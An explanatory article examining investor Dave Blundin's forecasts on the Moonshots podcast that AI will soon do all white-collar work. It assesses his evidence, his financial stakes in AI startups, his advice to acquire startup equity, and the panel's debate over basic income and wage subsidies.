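# Dave Blundin on AI job displacement and the economic transition

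## Who Dave Blundin is and how Moonshots talks about jobs

Dave Blundin is a founder and venture capital investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a regular co-host of *Moonshots*, entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's podcast on AI and other fast-moving technologies. On the show in 2025 and 2026, he argued that AI will soon be able to do almost all white-collar work, meaning paid work done mainly with information, such as law, accounting, consulting, software and administration. He expects the rewards to go to owners more than to wage earners, so he urges people to found, join or back startups. He is not an economist, and most of his comments on the subject come from long spoken conversations.

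### From neural networks to venture capital

The fullest account of Blundin's career comes from his own firm, Link Ventures. It says he took a degree in computer science at MIT and did research in its AI lab on neural networks, the software, trained on examples, that underlies today's AI. As early as 1992, at a company called Scan-Optics, he was "quantizing" such networks, which means storing their numbers in a coarser form so that they need less computing power. Engineers still use the technique to cut the cost of running large models. Link calls him the "godfather of quantization", but it has an interest in promoting its founder. XPRIZE's *Dave Blundin*, a biography from the prize foundation on whose board he sits, also mentions the MIT research, but it shares whole phrases with Link's account, so the two hardly count as independent sources.

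Blundin has spent most of his career starting companies. Link credits him with co-founding 23, at least five of which reached valuations of $100 million or more. The Org's directory profile, *Dave Blundin*, names two early ones, DataSage (acquired by the software company Vignette in a stock deal) and Course Advisor (from which Link grew). He chairs EverQuote, a Nasdaq-listed online insurance marketplace, and Vestmark, which makes software for wealth managers. The Org says Vestmark's system holds over $400 billion in assets, while XPRIZE says over $1 trillion and Link says over $2 trillion, presumably because these are versions of the same biography from different dates.

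Link also says that he currently teaches a class of about 100 students at MIT called "AI for Impact: Venture Studio." The title suggests that the class is closely related to his work at Link Ventures. The firm reports that 75% of the founding teams it backs have ties to Harvard or MIT, and it offers young companies office space, housing, payroll and computing power as well as money. It provides much of this support at Link Studio, an incubator Blundin founded in 2006 that now occupies 40,000 square feet a short walk from both universities.

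### The show and its regulars

In a typical *Moonshots* episode, the hosts, who call each other "mates", discuss the latest AI news as a panel for two hours or more. Ten episodes came out between late August and mid-September 2026. The show notes list Blundin on nine of them, and the tenth was an interview that Diamandis did alone.

Diamandis, who trained as a physician and founded XPRIZE and Singularity University, sets the agenda. Salim Ismail founded OpenExO, which advises companies on reorganising themselves around new technology. Alexander Wissner-Gross is a computer scientist with a Harvard doctorate in physics and the founder of Reified. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Intelligent Internet, is almost a fifth regular. He joined five of those ten episodes, and the Abundance Summit's *Moonshots Podcast Live Episode* (2026) billed him alongside the other four.

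Jobs come up often on *Moonshots*, usually alongside other topics. StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, an episode list from a service that transcribes and summarises podcasts by machine, includes a February 2026 title that pairs "Job Loss Continues" with a story about OpenAI's succession plan. "Consulting Gets Replaced" followed in early March, and "The CS Job Collapse" appeared later that month alongside Nvidia's revenue forecast. In another March episode, transcribed in StationLM's *Elon's $5 Trillion Bet, the End of Human Drivers* (2026), Diamandis said the show's mission was to "get you excited about the abundance that's coming" and to point out opportunities for entrepreneurs, investors, students and parents. He added that "the singularity is not going to wait". On *Moonshots*, "the singularity" means the current period of very fast AI progress as well as a single future moment.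 The show covers layoffs as part of its focus on getting ahead of change, and the discussion tends to move quickly from who loses work to what listeners could build.

Three terms come up whenever the hosts discuss how people would live if wages disappeared. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, enough for a minimum standard of living. Universal high income (UHI) is Elon Musk's name for a future in which AI and robots make goods so cheap that everyone lives well. Andrew Yang, who ran for US president on a version of UBI, was a guest on a March 2026 episode titled "UBI Before UHI". Equity is a share in the ownership of a company. Blundin's advice depends heavily on how equity differs from a salary. An employee earns money for working, while a shareholder gains when the company becomes more valuable, even if it employs hardly anyone.

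### What it means for AI to "take" a job

People on the show and elsewhere use "AI will replace this job" to make at least four different claims. The telephone operator is a good example for separating them because we know how that job ended. In the interview *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, the economist Michael Webb says that a way to connect calls automatically existed in 1892. Yet the number of human operators kept rising until 1920, and by then AT&T, which employed them, was the largest employer in America.

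Capability is what a machine can do, and machines could connect telephone calls from 1892. Adoption is employers' actual use of the machine, which lagged by decades. Displacement happens to particular people, so an operator who lost her job in 1910 because her exchange had installed an automatic switch would count as displaced. Net job loss counts new jobs as well as lost ones. Among operators it did not begin until after 1920, because expanding exchanges hired more women than automatic ones let go. An inventor who said in 1892 that machines could do the operator's job would have been correct, but total operator employment did not start to fall for at least another 28 years.

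Most disagreements over Blundin's forecast depend on which of these he means. AICV's *Moonshots Podcast* (2026), a brief on an April 2026 episode from an AI news site for California's Coachella Valley, makes the same distinction, noting that "capability and deployment at scale are distinct thresholds". According to AICV, Ismail and Wissner-Gross answered Blundin with points about slow adoption and new jobs but did not dispute his claim about capability. In late August the hosts also discussed why only 4% of companies were cutting jobs because of AI. That figure measures displacement, so Blundin could accept it and still hold that the software can do the work.

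Blundin sometimes distinguishes between what AI can do and whether it will be adopted. In the March episode on Musk's chip plans, he told Diamandis he was "kind of worried" about self-driving cars. He did not doubt the technology, but he thought the price of computing could slow its adoption. A car uses roughly one whole AI chip, he said, and by the end of the year the same chip could perform brain surgery or discover new mathematics, so driving people around might not be worth the chip.

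### What he stands to gain

Link invests in companies from before they have a product up to their first large funding round. It has more companies to choose from if more MIT graduates start AI companies, and those companies find more customers if more large employers believe that AI can do office work. Blundin therefore profits both when people accept his forecast and when they follow his advice.

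The three co-hosts who debate jobs with Blundin also have a stake in startups. Link Studio lists Diamandis as co-founder and partner of Link-XPV, a fund that he and Blundin run together. KKCG, an investor in the fund, says it targets AI startups at the seed and incubation stages. Show notes up to 5 September 2026 included an invitation to apply to "Dave's and my new fund", but later episodes' notes do not. Wissner-Gross also appears on Link's team page, and Ismail is a partner in a separate venture fund. The hosts also draw on the work of Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist known for his research on information technology and productivity, who is an adviser to Link.

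Blitzy is the most direct case. The company sells software that studies a large firm's existing code, then runs thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) on it for days or weeks. It advertised in the notes of all ten episodes from late August to mid-September. Link owns part of Blitzy. Blitzy (2024) named Link among the investors who supplied its first $4.4 million, and when Blitzy raised $200 million in May 2026, at a valuation of $1.4 billion, it listed Link among the existing investors putting in more. Neither announcement gives the size of Link's holding. In a testimonial for Link, Blitzy's chief executive, Brian Elliott, says the company began as two founders sharing a desk at Link Studio and thanks Blundin for "opening doors through introductions, podcasting, and referrals". The episode notes include an invitation to book a Blitzy demo but no mention that one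 of the hosts is an owner, though the hosts may well say so on air.

Link uses the podcast to market itself to founders, citing on its home page more than 10 million views of "Peter Diamandis and Dave Blundin's" show. Some of Blundin's remarks are also closely related to his own projects. In the clips that open the March episode, he says that anyone who can get more computing out of less silicon for self-driving cars will be "an instant billionaire". Link Studio is incubating QuanTM, a venture that aims to make AI models much cheaper to run by quantizing them.

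Blundin's financial interest is a good reason to discount what he says about the products of companies he part-owns. Blitzy's claim that it makes engineering five times faster at some of the world's largest enterprises, for example, comes from a company he has a stake in. But his interest doesn't make his forecasts false, and he may well have held his beliefs before he had a stake in them, since he was working on neural networks decades before there was a boom to invest in. He also backs his advice with money. Samir Dutta, founder of the AI company Farsight, recalls working on Wall Street and thinking about business school when Blundin told him to find two MIT friends and start a company instead, promising "I'll write you the check". An investor who wanted only to promote his holdings could have done so for less money. Ismail's and Wissner-Gross's objections also show that people who share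 his interests can disagree with him.

The people around Blundin may bias him more than the money does. He spends his days among founders who are trying to automate things, many of them gifted and very young, and he sees few of the insurers or county offices that would have to adopt the technology. When the show recorded an episode at Link in 2025, the audience voted that a place at the startup school Y Combinator, or a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to leave university, was worth more than an MIT or Harvard degree. *Moonshots EP 175*, an unsigned set of listener's notes, points out the obvious problem that the voters were AI founders from MIT and Harvard.

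### A spoken record

Blundin's views on jobs are scattered across hours of conversation, and the transcripts are machine-generated. StationLM's transcript of the March episode identifies speakers only by letter and lists six, though there are four hosts, probably because it labels voices in clips as extra speakers. Blundin is Speaker B, who replies when Diamandis asks "Dave" for comments about six minutes in.

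The summaries at the top of such pages are less reliable than the transcripts. For the same episode, StationLM's quotation box credits Diamandis with calling Musk's chip factory the most important endeavour in human history, but Blundin said it. The box also joins Blundin's sentence to one about exploring the universe, which sounds like a clip of Musk, though the transcript also labels it with Diamandis's letter. For episode 220, an interview with Musk, the quotation box in StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* attributes to Musk both the question of when all white-collar work will be gone and the answer, though one of the hosts almost certainly asked the question.

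Editing can also distort Blundin's remarks. *Moonshots* opens with a minute of highlights, and in the March highlights Blundin says he is "kind of worried" and then, immediately, that a self-driving car uses a full chip. The cut removes his explanation that more valuable uses would crowd the cars out, so a remark about priorities sounds like a vague complaint about hardware.

There are also errors in names and numbers. The listener's notes on the 2025 episode misspell Mercor, an AI recruiting company in Link's portfolio, as "Merkore". In the March transcript, Wissner-Gross estimates how much of the Moon a scheme for building computers there would use up, and the figure appears as "3,100,000th". He must have said three hundred-thousandths, because shortly afterwards he puts a scheme a thousand times larger at about 3% of the Moon's mass.

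A quote from Blundin is safe to use only when the surrounding conversation makes clear who is speaking and what he is answering. For example, in the headline of AICV's brief on the April episode, Blundin claims that AI could replace 99% of white-collar jobs within two years. But in the brief's text, the 99% is Diamandis's estimate, given in a poll of the panel, of the chance that AI could replace one such job picked at random.

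## What Blundin expects to happen to white-collar and entry-level work

In the summer of 2025, Blundin spoke of a short race. By the spring of 2026, he was saying flatly that AI will very soon be able to do all white-collar work. He doesn't estimate how many people will lose their jobs, and he is much clearer about what the software can do than about when employers will act on it.

### From a "sprint" to "all white-collar work"

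In early June 2025, Diamandis, Blundin and Ismail discussed job loss with Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive. They started from a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI was displacing workers faster than people could adapt. According to *Moonshots EP 176* (2025), a set of notes on the episode, Gawdat predicted 20–40% unemployment in some sectors within two to three years. Blundin introduced the phrase "singularity sprint", which can't be checked against events but suggests a brief period in which people have to move fast, as he also says in later episodes.

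By late September, Blundin and Diamandis were discussing graduates with Mostaque and Brian Elliott of Blitzy. Two of the four panelists had a stake in a company that automates software work. *Moonshots EP 197* (2025) describes a chart in which college graduates stayed unemployed longer than people without degrees. The chart measures how long people search for work, and a group with long searches can still have a low unemployment rate. The panel also saw that the share of Americans who call college "very important" had fallen from 75% in 2010 to 35%.

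Blundin and Diamandis interviewed Elon Musk in December for an episode released in January 2026. According to StationLM, Musk thinks AI can do "half or more" of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", meaning physical work. Blundin soon went further.

Blundin made his fullest statement on work on 21 March 2026, in episode 240 of Moonshots, *NVIDIA's $1 Trillion Prediction, Anthropic Beats OpenAI, Tesla vs. TSMC* (2026), transcribed by StationLM. He said that AI had spread from programmers to the rest of the office and that people were badly underestimating the next year. He also dismissed the idea that the slump in graduate hiring was cyclical. He came closest to giving a date when he discussed consumers. He said companies already know what to do with cheap AI, "automate everything and have it turn to profit", but ordinary people don't. He thought somebody had to work out how to connect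 AI with happiness or a sense of purpose "within the next year, because otherwise it's just chaos".

Three and a half weeks later, in episode 247, he said that AI would be able to do all white-collar work. According to AICV, he repeated the claim without qualification and treated it as an established fact.

Blundin's position on jobs is clear only up to April. He was still on the *Moonshots* panel in mid-September. On 28 August the hosts discussed the finding that only 4% of companies were cutting jobs because of AI, but the show notes list the topic without anyone's opinion. It is also hard to judge how much Blundin's position changed before April. AI improved a great deal over those ten months, and someone who had always expected it to do office work would naturally have spoken more boldly as it improved.

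### Who said 99%

Diamandis, not Blundin, gave the 99% figure in AICV's headline, in answer to the panel poll about the next two years. He seems to have been repeating an estimate he had heard from someone at Google DeepMind.

The headline is about right on the size of the claim. If there is a 99% chance that AI could replace a job picked at random, then on average 99% of such jobs are replaceable. Someone could hold that view because he is sure AI will manage only 99 of every 100 office jobs, or because he thinks it will manage all of them but sees a 1% chance that the whole forecast is wrong. Blundin's "all" is closer to the second view. He goes further than the poll on how much work AI will be able to do, but he is vaguer about when, since the two-year timeframe comes from Diamandis's figure and "imminently" is AICV's word.

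"Could be replaced" here refers to capability. AICV reports Blundin's claim as one about what AI "will be capable of", and this reading fits the rest of the episode better. *Elon Musk vs. Sam Altman, AI Job Loss, and OpenAI's $852B Valuation*, a summary of the same discussion, says the hosts covered a rebound in software engineering jobs, layoffs in marketing, sales and customer relations, and the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that higher productivity will cause a jobs boom. The software rebound would count against a claim that white-collar jobs were already vanishing across the board, but it is compatible with a forecast about what AI will be able to do.

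That compatibility makes the forecast harder to test. Software that can do each of a job's tasks on request may still be unable to hold the position for six months, notice what nobody mentioned and take responsibility for mistakes. Blundin doesn't say whether by doing a job he means completing its tasks on request or holding the position, but his example from one of his own companies suggests something close to holding the position.

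### What changed at Vestmark

Blundin, who chairs Vestmark, said in March that many employees tried to automate their own jobs when the company began rolling out AI. They "react through emails and slacks", but they had no way to connect Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those systems. They had to copy text from their email, paste it into the model and copy the answer back, which Blundin called "such a pain in the butt".

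Much office work consists of reading a message, looking something up, and then replying or passing the message on. A chatbot can draft the reply, but if it can't see the inbox, a person has to copy text between the two, which can take as long as writing the reply would have. Programmers escaped this problem early because their work sits in files that an AI tool can open directly. Blundin estimated that they had been getting the benefit for about a year while "the rest of the business" had not.

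Blundin thought OpenClaw had removed the obstacle. OpenClaw is free software, written by Peter Steinberger, that lets an AI model work around the clock as an agent and take instructions through messaging apps. Amazon had just made it possible to run OpenClaw in its cloud service, which Blundin considered secure enough for company data. He said the agent was then connected to all of Vestmark's email and "everything else". It could read the message and act on it without anybody copying text back and forth.

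Blundin told this story to support Ismail, who had just said that work passed from one human to another would "essentially evaporate" once agents could improve their own procedures. Blundin called that "dead right". (Ismail doesn't conclude that jobs will disappear overall, since he also expects many more companies.)

The Vestmark story convincingly explains why AI that could write a good email in 2023 had so little effect on people who write emails for a living, and why that might change quickly. But it is very weak evidence of displacement. Blundin had opened his Amazon account the night before the recording, and he was impressed that it took less than ten minutes. He described the installation but gave no figures for hours saved or positions cut. He also did not discuss what happens when the agent makes a mistake. A wealth manager's correspondence is full of confidential client matters,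 and a deceptive email could trick an agent that reads every incoming message.

Even if the agents work well, their effect on headcount depends on how much work there is. The summary of a February episode in Moonshots' *Ben Horowitz* (2026) includes the idea that a threefold gain in productivity displaces as much labour as replacing jobs outright, but doesn't identify the speaker who made the point. If each employee gets three times as much done, a company with a fixed amount of work needs only a third of its staff, even though AI can't do any one person's whole job. But if cheaper work brings in three times as many orders, the company still needs all its staff. Blundin's example addresses the productivity gain but not how demand would change.

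### Cheap answers and scarce chips

The other half of Blundin's reasoning is that AI models are getting much cheaper to run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that getting the same answer to a hard problem cost about a thousand times less with the company's latest model than with its first reasoning model 16 months earlier. Blundin found this believable and expected costs to keep falling. For some 40 years, he said, researchers cared about the cost of training neural networks and ignored the cost of running them, because the networks weren't capable enough for it to matter. Now that models improve by reasoning for longer, engineers have a strong incentive to cut that cost, and he thinks they have only been trying for about two years. He mocked people who had just seen a thousandfold improvement and were predicting only a twofold one for the coming year.

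Wissner-Gross was more careful on the same point. He said some of the gain was a one-off, because developers had been spending almost nothing on reasoning and could increase that spending enormously before the cost became noticeable. That "free lunch" was running out at several leading labs, and further progress would need new ideas. He expected those ideas to arrive, so his conclusion was close to Blundin's, but extrapolating directly from the past 16 months would be a mistake.

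Blundin also described a hard limit on the supply of AI chips. Nvidia, the main designer of these chips, had already reserved 70% of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity for one of its most advanced types of chip, and "you just can't make more chips" until someone builds more factories. This seems to conflict with a forecast that AI can take over all office work very soon. The two are easier to reconcile if scarce chips go to whoever can pay most for them, which is how he explained his worry about self-driving cars. An hour of a lawyer's or programmer's work is worth more than an hour of a taxi driver's, so by his logic office workers would be among the first to be replaced. He doesn't draw that conclusion in the March episode, but he did tell Ismail that anyone offered "1 billion employees with an IQ of 180 each" would find something for them to do.

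### Which jobs he names

Blundin's claim covers a whole category of work, but his own examples come from a small part of it. In March he talked about programmers and the office staff of a financial software company. Other people brought up the professions usually associated with this kind of forecast. Diamandis predicted that what was happening to computer science graduates would spread to lawyers, accountants and medical school graduates. Ismail mentioned civil servants, because so much of government consists of fixed procedures such as renewing passports. "Consulting Gets Replaced" was an episode title, so it isn't evidence of what any one host thinks.

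Blundin has run software companies for decades and can speak with some authority about how they work. But software is unusually well suited to AI, because the work is already digital and it's easy to check whether a program runs, so his experience may be weaker evidence about other fields. A law firm or a hospital has licensing rules, liability and clients who want to talk to a person, and Blundin doesn't explain how agents would get past those.

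Blundin's forecast doesn't cover physical work. AICV points out that most jobs in the Coachella Valley are in hospitality, services and trades, which it doesn't include, while administrative and marketing staff at local hotels and estate agencies are included.

### The first job after college

In the March episode, the main evidence about entry-level work came from a social media post by an account called Tech Layoff Tracker. Diamandis read out its figures on one unnamed professor's computer science students.

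| Students leaving in | Found a job | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 89% | $94,000 |
| Spring 2024 | 71% | not given |
| Autumn 2024 | 43% | not given |
| Spring 2025 | 31% | not given |
| Spring 2026 | 19% | below $61,000 |

Blundin accepted the numbers without question. He said, "Look at that number, 19% placed," and told listeners there was "no other path forward" than founding or joining a startup.

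The figures are too weak to support that conclusion. Diamandis gave no university, no class size and no definition of a placement. The figures also come from a post by an account that collects bad news about tech jobs, which is more likely to feature a professor whose students are struggling. The episode came out on 21 March, before most students due to finish that spring had graduated, so the 19% in the last row will rise if the professor counted earlier classes some months after they left. StationLM's summary makes the collapse look steeper by saying it took 18 months, when autumn 2023 to spring 2026 is about two and a half years.

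Chance is a less serious worry, because in a class of 30 the drop would be from 27 students with jobs in the first group to six in the last, which luck alone would hardly ever cause. Pay also fell by about a third, which suggests that employers wanted these students less, not just that the students had become choosier. Job prospects probably did get much worse for this professor's students, and Wissner-Gross said he had seen the same thing anecdotally.

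Blundin's own dates count against his view that AI caused the decline. If programmers had been getting real use out of AI for about a year by March 2026, the benefit began around the spring of 2025. By then the professor's placement rate had already fallen from 89% to 31%, which is more than four-fifths of the whole drop. Employers may have stopped hiring juniors in anticipation of what AI would soon do, so AI could still be a cause. But because most of the decline came before programmers found AI useful, the cyclical explanation that Blundin dismisses could account for much of it.

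Blundin also used the figures to support a larger forecast about pay. He cited Musk's prediction that the economy will grow tenfold in ten years, or about 26% a year, and said the new wealth would go into shares and physical assets rather than "W2 paychecks" (wages, after the tax form on which American employers report them). "Look at the data right in front of you," he told Diamandis. Those data were the job prospects of one professor's students, and they don't show how a growing economy would divide its income between workers and owners.

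His narrower claim that AI can shut people out of work without anyone being fired holds up best. In April the hosts attributed young developers' trouble to hiring freezes, which would explain how software jobs could recover overall while new graduates still found nothing. A company that lets its experienced engineers use agents and stops recruiting juniors announces no layoffs, and it could truthfully tell a survey that it isn't cutting jobs because of AI.

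## What he tells people and governments to do

Blundin advises anyone shut out of wage work to become an owner. He is far more definite about this than about what governments should do. His most specific public policy proposal is a payroll subsidy, which he sketched in about a minute.

### "Get on cap tables"

Blundin spent about half a minute of episode 240 of Moonshots arguing that everyone needs to get onto a cap table, the list of who owns how much of a company. His reasoning was that if the gains from Musk's tenfold growth go to shares and physical assets rather than W-2 pay, people who live on a salary will miss most of them.

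Founding a company is only one way to do that, and Blundin said "there's room for everybody." He said people could also join a startup early and take part of their pay in shares, or become seed investors, who put in money at the start. They could also advise founders or introduce them to useful people, presumably in return for a small stake.

Blundin was scathing about graduate school. He said that enrolling to wait out the bad job market would mean sleeping through the singularity and "absolutely screwing yourself". He was gentler about undergraduate degrees. In episode 236, transcribed in Moonshots' *Andrew Yang* (2026), he told a school superintendent that for now students should apply to college as usual and use AI every day.

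Blundin also told listeners to buy a $300 plane ticket to San Francisco, spend two days talking to people in the coffee shops around Mission Bay, and then go home and "tune everybody else out", especially anyone who thinks the slump is cyclical. The trip sounds worthwhile, but someone deciding whether to give up a salary needs to hear from people whose startups failed, who are less likely to be in those coffee shops.

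His urgency dates to at least June 2025. According to Moonshots' *AI Experts Debate AI Job Loss, The End of Privacy*, a set of notes on episode 176, the "singularity sprint" is an anxious rush to launch ventures before AI erodes people's leverage. The wording may be the note-taker's, not Blundin's, but it fits what he said later. If AI can eventually do a founder's work too, people have to acquire their shares while their work is still worth something to a company. This limits the advice, since the sprint may be over before a child who is ten today reaches working age.

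### Tenfold growth and the share that goes to pay

The US economy is growing far more slowly than the 26% a year that Musk's prediction requires. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). That was a strong quarter, helped by investment in AI. At 4.3% a year, the economy would grow by about 52% in ten years and take about 55 years to grow tenfold. Growth could still speed up, but the productivity figures don't show that yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of annual increases over the past two years.

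Blundin's claim about the direction of pay has stronger support. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026), 2026 will probably be the first year the share falls below half since records began in 1929.

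But workers still receive about half of all income, and Blundin's two predictions are hard to reconcile. If the economy grew tenfold and labour's share halved, total pay would still be five times today's level. For total pay to stay flat, labour's share would have to fall from 49.6% to about 5%. Most people's wages could also stagnate if a few highly paid employees took the increase, but Blundin doesn't make that argument. Without it, wages would stagnate only if growth were much slower than Musk predicts or labour's share fell far more than it ever has on record.

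A weaker version of his argument holds up well. If company profits grow even somewhat faster than wages over the next decade, people who own shares will do better than people who don't. But that is a reason to own shares of any kind, and the easiest way for most Americans to do so is through a 401(k), a workplace retirement account that usually holds stock funds. Blundin told listeners not to put their money in one but gave no reason, and Ismail changed the subject. Elsewhere in the episode, Blundin predicted that all five major AI labs would be worth trillions of dollars. Someone who believes that could reasonably prefer a low-fee fund that holds every large technology company to a small stake in one startup.

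### What a small stake is worth

Most people who "join somebody else" will get a very small stake. A post on the forum of Carta, which makes software for tracking startup ownership, describes a sample offer with a salary of $153,000 and options, earned over four years, on 0.054% of the company. The offer could list the options as worth $26,000 a year, but the post argues for stating the percentage instead because a dollar figure for a young company's shares is misleading.

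That stake then shrinks each time the company raises money, because it issues new shares and existing shareholders own a smaller fraction. Investors call this dilution. SaaStr, a publication for software founders, gives the example of the finance company Ramp, which has raised money at least a dozen times, selling 5% or 6% of the company each time. Twelve rounds at 5% leave an early employee with 54% of her original percentage.

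The table below is based on the Carta offer, with invented sale prices. It assumes the employee turned down a job paying $26,000 a year more, so she has given up $104,000 after four years.

| Outcome | Company sells for | Later funding rounds | Her final stake | Her shares | After forgone pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | nothing | any number | worthless | $0 | −$104,000 |
| Modest | $200 million | two at 6% | 0.048% | $95,000 | −$9,000 |
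| Large | $2 billion | twelve at 5% | 0.029% | $584,000 | +$480,000 |

These figures overstate the startup's payoff because they leave out tax, the price she has to pay to exercise her options, and investors' usual right to get their money back first. If every company either failed or sold for $2 billion, she would need a better than one-in-six chance of the sale to break even. Blundin didn't give any odds in episode 240.

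Even the large outcome would be less than many listeners probably imagine when they hear "massive wealth". *Is It Possible to Achieve Equitable Equity for Startup Employees?* (2015), a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), discussed the complaint that most staff at a successful startup get "a nice bonus, but nothing life changing". A $10 billion sale would bring the employee in the table about $2.9 million, which would change her life, but very few companies sell for that much.

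Blundin's examples tend to come from the most successful companies. According to RDCO (2026), Ray Data Co's notes on episode 249, he calculated that 0.1% of OpenAI, earned over four years, was worth about $1 billion. That is roughly right for one of the most valuable private companies in history, but it is a poor guide to the value of a job offer from a ten-person startup. Blundin can spread his investments across a fund's many companies, whereas an employee has one job at a time and usually loses both her salary and the value of her shares if the company fails.

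### Whether everyone can do it

Blundin thinks entrepreneurship suits everyone, but Diamandis and Yang don't. In episode 240, Diamandis summed up Blundin's view as "the only career of the future is being an entrepreneur", then immediately added that it wasn't for everybody. Blundin disagreed: "It is for everybody." In his view, people who aren't founders can join one. StationLM's quotation box for the episode wrongly credits Diamandis's line to Blundin.

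Yang also calls entrepreneurship the only career path people can rely on, but he thinks it is wrong for about 80% of people, including one of his own sons. Gawdat raised a similar objection in June 2025, calling the panel's optimism "problems of privilege". Ismail answered him by describing an Uber driver who had moved into managing car rentals on Turo and homes on Airbnb. The driver did well, but both businesses depend on somebody owning a car or a home to rent out.

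By April 2026 listeners were also writing in to complain that not everyone can be an entrepreneur and that the hosts had laughed at the worries of people on lower incomes. RDCO reports that the hosts spent about 25 minutes responding and that Diamandis apologised for sounding dismissive. Blundin replied that after artificial general intelligence everyone will be "a founder, joiner, or investor" and that all other paths will disappear.

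This advice suits people who lack the temperament to start a company, but it does little for people who can't afford the risk. Yang described a 50-year-old friend with three children and a mortgage who had recently been laid off from a six-figure job at a bank. To invest, he would have to risk the savings that cover his mortgage, and US rules reserve most private share offerings for people with high incomes or substantial wealth. Advising works best for people founders already want to know. He could join a startup, but would probably have to accept lower pay in return for shares that might be worth nothing, and at 50 he has less time to make up the loss.

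He would also have to find a startup that wanted him. Yang runs Noble Mobile, a startup that spent several months trying to hire junior engineers until its technology chief decided that AI tools were good enough to do without them. If Blundin is right about what AI can do, startups will need very few new employees, because they will be the first companies to automate. This is the most serious problem with his answer, because his route out of wage work depends on startups hiring large numbers of people.

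The hosts had a good reply on age, citing an average of 45 for founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies. That should encourage anyone who thinks startups are only for people in their twenties, but the figure covers only founders who succeeded. It doesn't show how many 45-year-olds tried and lost their savings.

Ismail gave the listeners a better answer when he said that "agency is the point, not entrepreneurship". His examples included freelancers, craftspeople, local business owners and members of co-operatives. An electrician with her own van has a business and customers without owning any part of a startup. Yang also recommends the trades and thinks human plumbers are safe for at least ten years, though he warned that a town can't employ ten times as many of them.

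Blundin offered another path about 15 minutes after saying there was none. Asked in episode 240 which job AI would automate last, he chose government work, followed by universities, because such employers will "continue to pay people for many years to come". He advised people who had enough money but nothing to do to "win the race" for those jobs. He was thinking of staff at his own companies, who all own shares, and he expected AI to start taking over their spreadsheets, database queries and code at the end of 2026. Yang's friend could apply for a government job too, but not everyone who applies will get one. Governments also raise much of their tax from wages, so mass job loss would shrink the budgets that pay for these jobs.

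### Yang's basic income and the alternatives

Yang argued on the show in March 2026 that UBI must come before UHI. He thought a 50-year-old middle manager with a mortgage, for example, would need a basic income to get from here to the plenty that Musk predicts. In episode 240, Ismail described UBI as a floor and UHI as a share of the upside.

Yang campaigned in 2020 on $1,000 a month and now thinks about $2,000 may be necessary. He put US output at around $84,000 a head, so paying every resident $24,000 a year would take 29% of it. He thinks the government is very unlikely to act soon and expects rich individuals to go first, perhaps by giving $100 million or $500 million to one area as a demonstration. At $2,000 a month, $500 million would support about 21,000 people for a year. That would be enough for a good pilot, but no group of donors could fund a national programme this way.

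Wissner-Gross asked whether UBI was the best policy. Governments could instead aim for universal basic services, making energy, housing and health care so cheap that a household could buy all it needs for about $100 a month. Or they could give everyone "universal basic equity", with dividends from a public investment fund like those of Alaska and Norway. He worried that handing out cash increases demand when the real task is to increase supply. Yang said he favoured all of it but that sending money was faster. Housing is the biggest cost for American families, and local zoning rules can delay new buildings for years even when they have funding.

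Universal basic equity is close to Blundin's own argument. If the gains from AI are going to shareholders, a public fund could make everyone a shareholder, including people who will never work at a startup. Blundin didn't take up the idea, and he sided with Yang on speed.

### What Blundin wants governments and AI companies to do

With Yang, Blundin was more specific about timing than he was in episode 240. He said job loss was "a 2026 thing" that would become huge in 2027, and he expected "rampant social unrest" in those two years unless somebody acted quickly. He supported stimulus cheques because they would be quick. But he thought people paid not to work lose their motivation "very, very quickly", and he cited the pandemic as proof without giving figures.

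He therefore also proposed that the government pay half or three-quarters of the wages when a company finds people new, productive work that involves AI and has a long-term future. He wanted companies to choose the work because he distrusts public works. His example was the Cape Cod Canal, which he said carries one boat a day while millions of cars queue to cross its bridges.

Wage subsidies keep people in work, but this one could be very expensive. Yang has warned that AI could displace 20–50% of 70 million US office workers, or 14 to 35 million people. If each cost $80,000 a year to employ, Blundin's subsidy would come to between $560 billion and $2.1 trillion a year. Somebody would also have to decide which jobs were new and had a future, or companies would relabel existing staff. Ismail said Canada's similar subsidies have so many rules that applying for them makes no sense. If AI can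 do all white-collar work, it also isn't clear what the subsidised office workers would do that companies couldn't get done more cheaply without them.

Blundin thinks politics is too slow to keep up with AI. He told Yang that elections come every four years, while AI is moving so fast that "four years is like 40 years". His own example of stimulus cheques counts against this, since Congress approved the first pandemic payments within weeks, without waiting for an election. He also said one-off taxes on billionaires would only postpone the problem, because the government would need the money again the following year. Yang pointed out that the proposals he had in mind were for a recurring tax, which he opposed because he thought billionaires would leave the country.

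Blundin was more perceptive about the risks of depending on billionaires. Rich donors used to buy influence through candidates and television advertising, he said, but Musk owns X, and the head of an AI company controls the data that shapes what its chatbot tells people. His phrase "all media" is an exaggeration, but if a few AI companies' owners paid for people's basic income, they would also have some control over what those people heard about the arrangement. Blundin suggested no remedy. Two weeks later, a listener asked whether fear of unrest would persuade AI billionaires to fund UBI, and he replied that greed had already given way to fear. As evidence, he cited the good character of Dario Amodei and of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, but he didn't mention any payments.

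Blundin has made a prediction about retraining but no proposal. In episode 240 he said that China had passed a law a few weeks earlier requiring employers to retrain anyone they lay off because of AI. He didn't name the law, and nobody on the panel asked about it. He expected one US state to copy it soon, and employers in all the others would then "race to fire people" before their own states followed. If he is right, a federal law that took effect immediately would do less damage than a series of state laws that employers could see coming.

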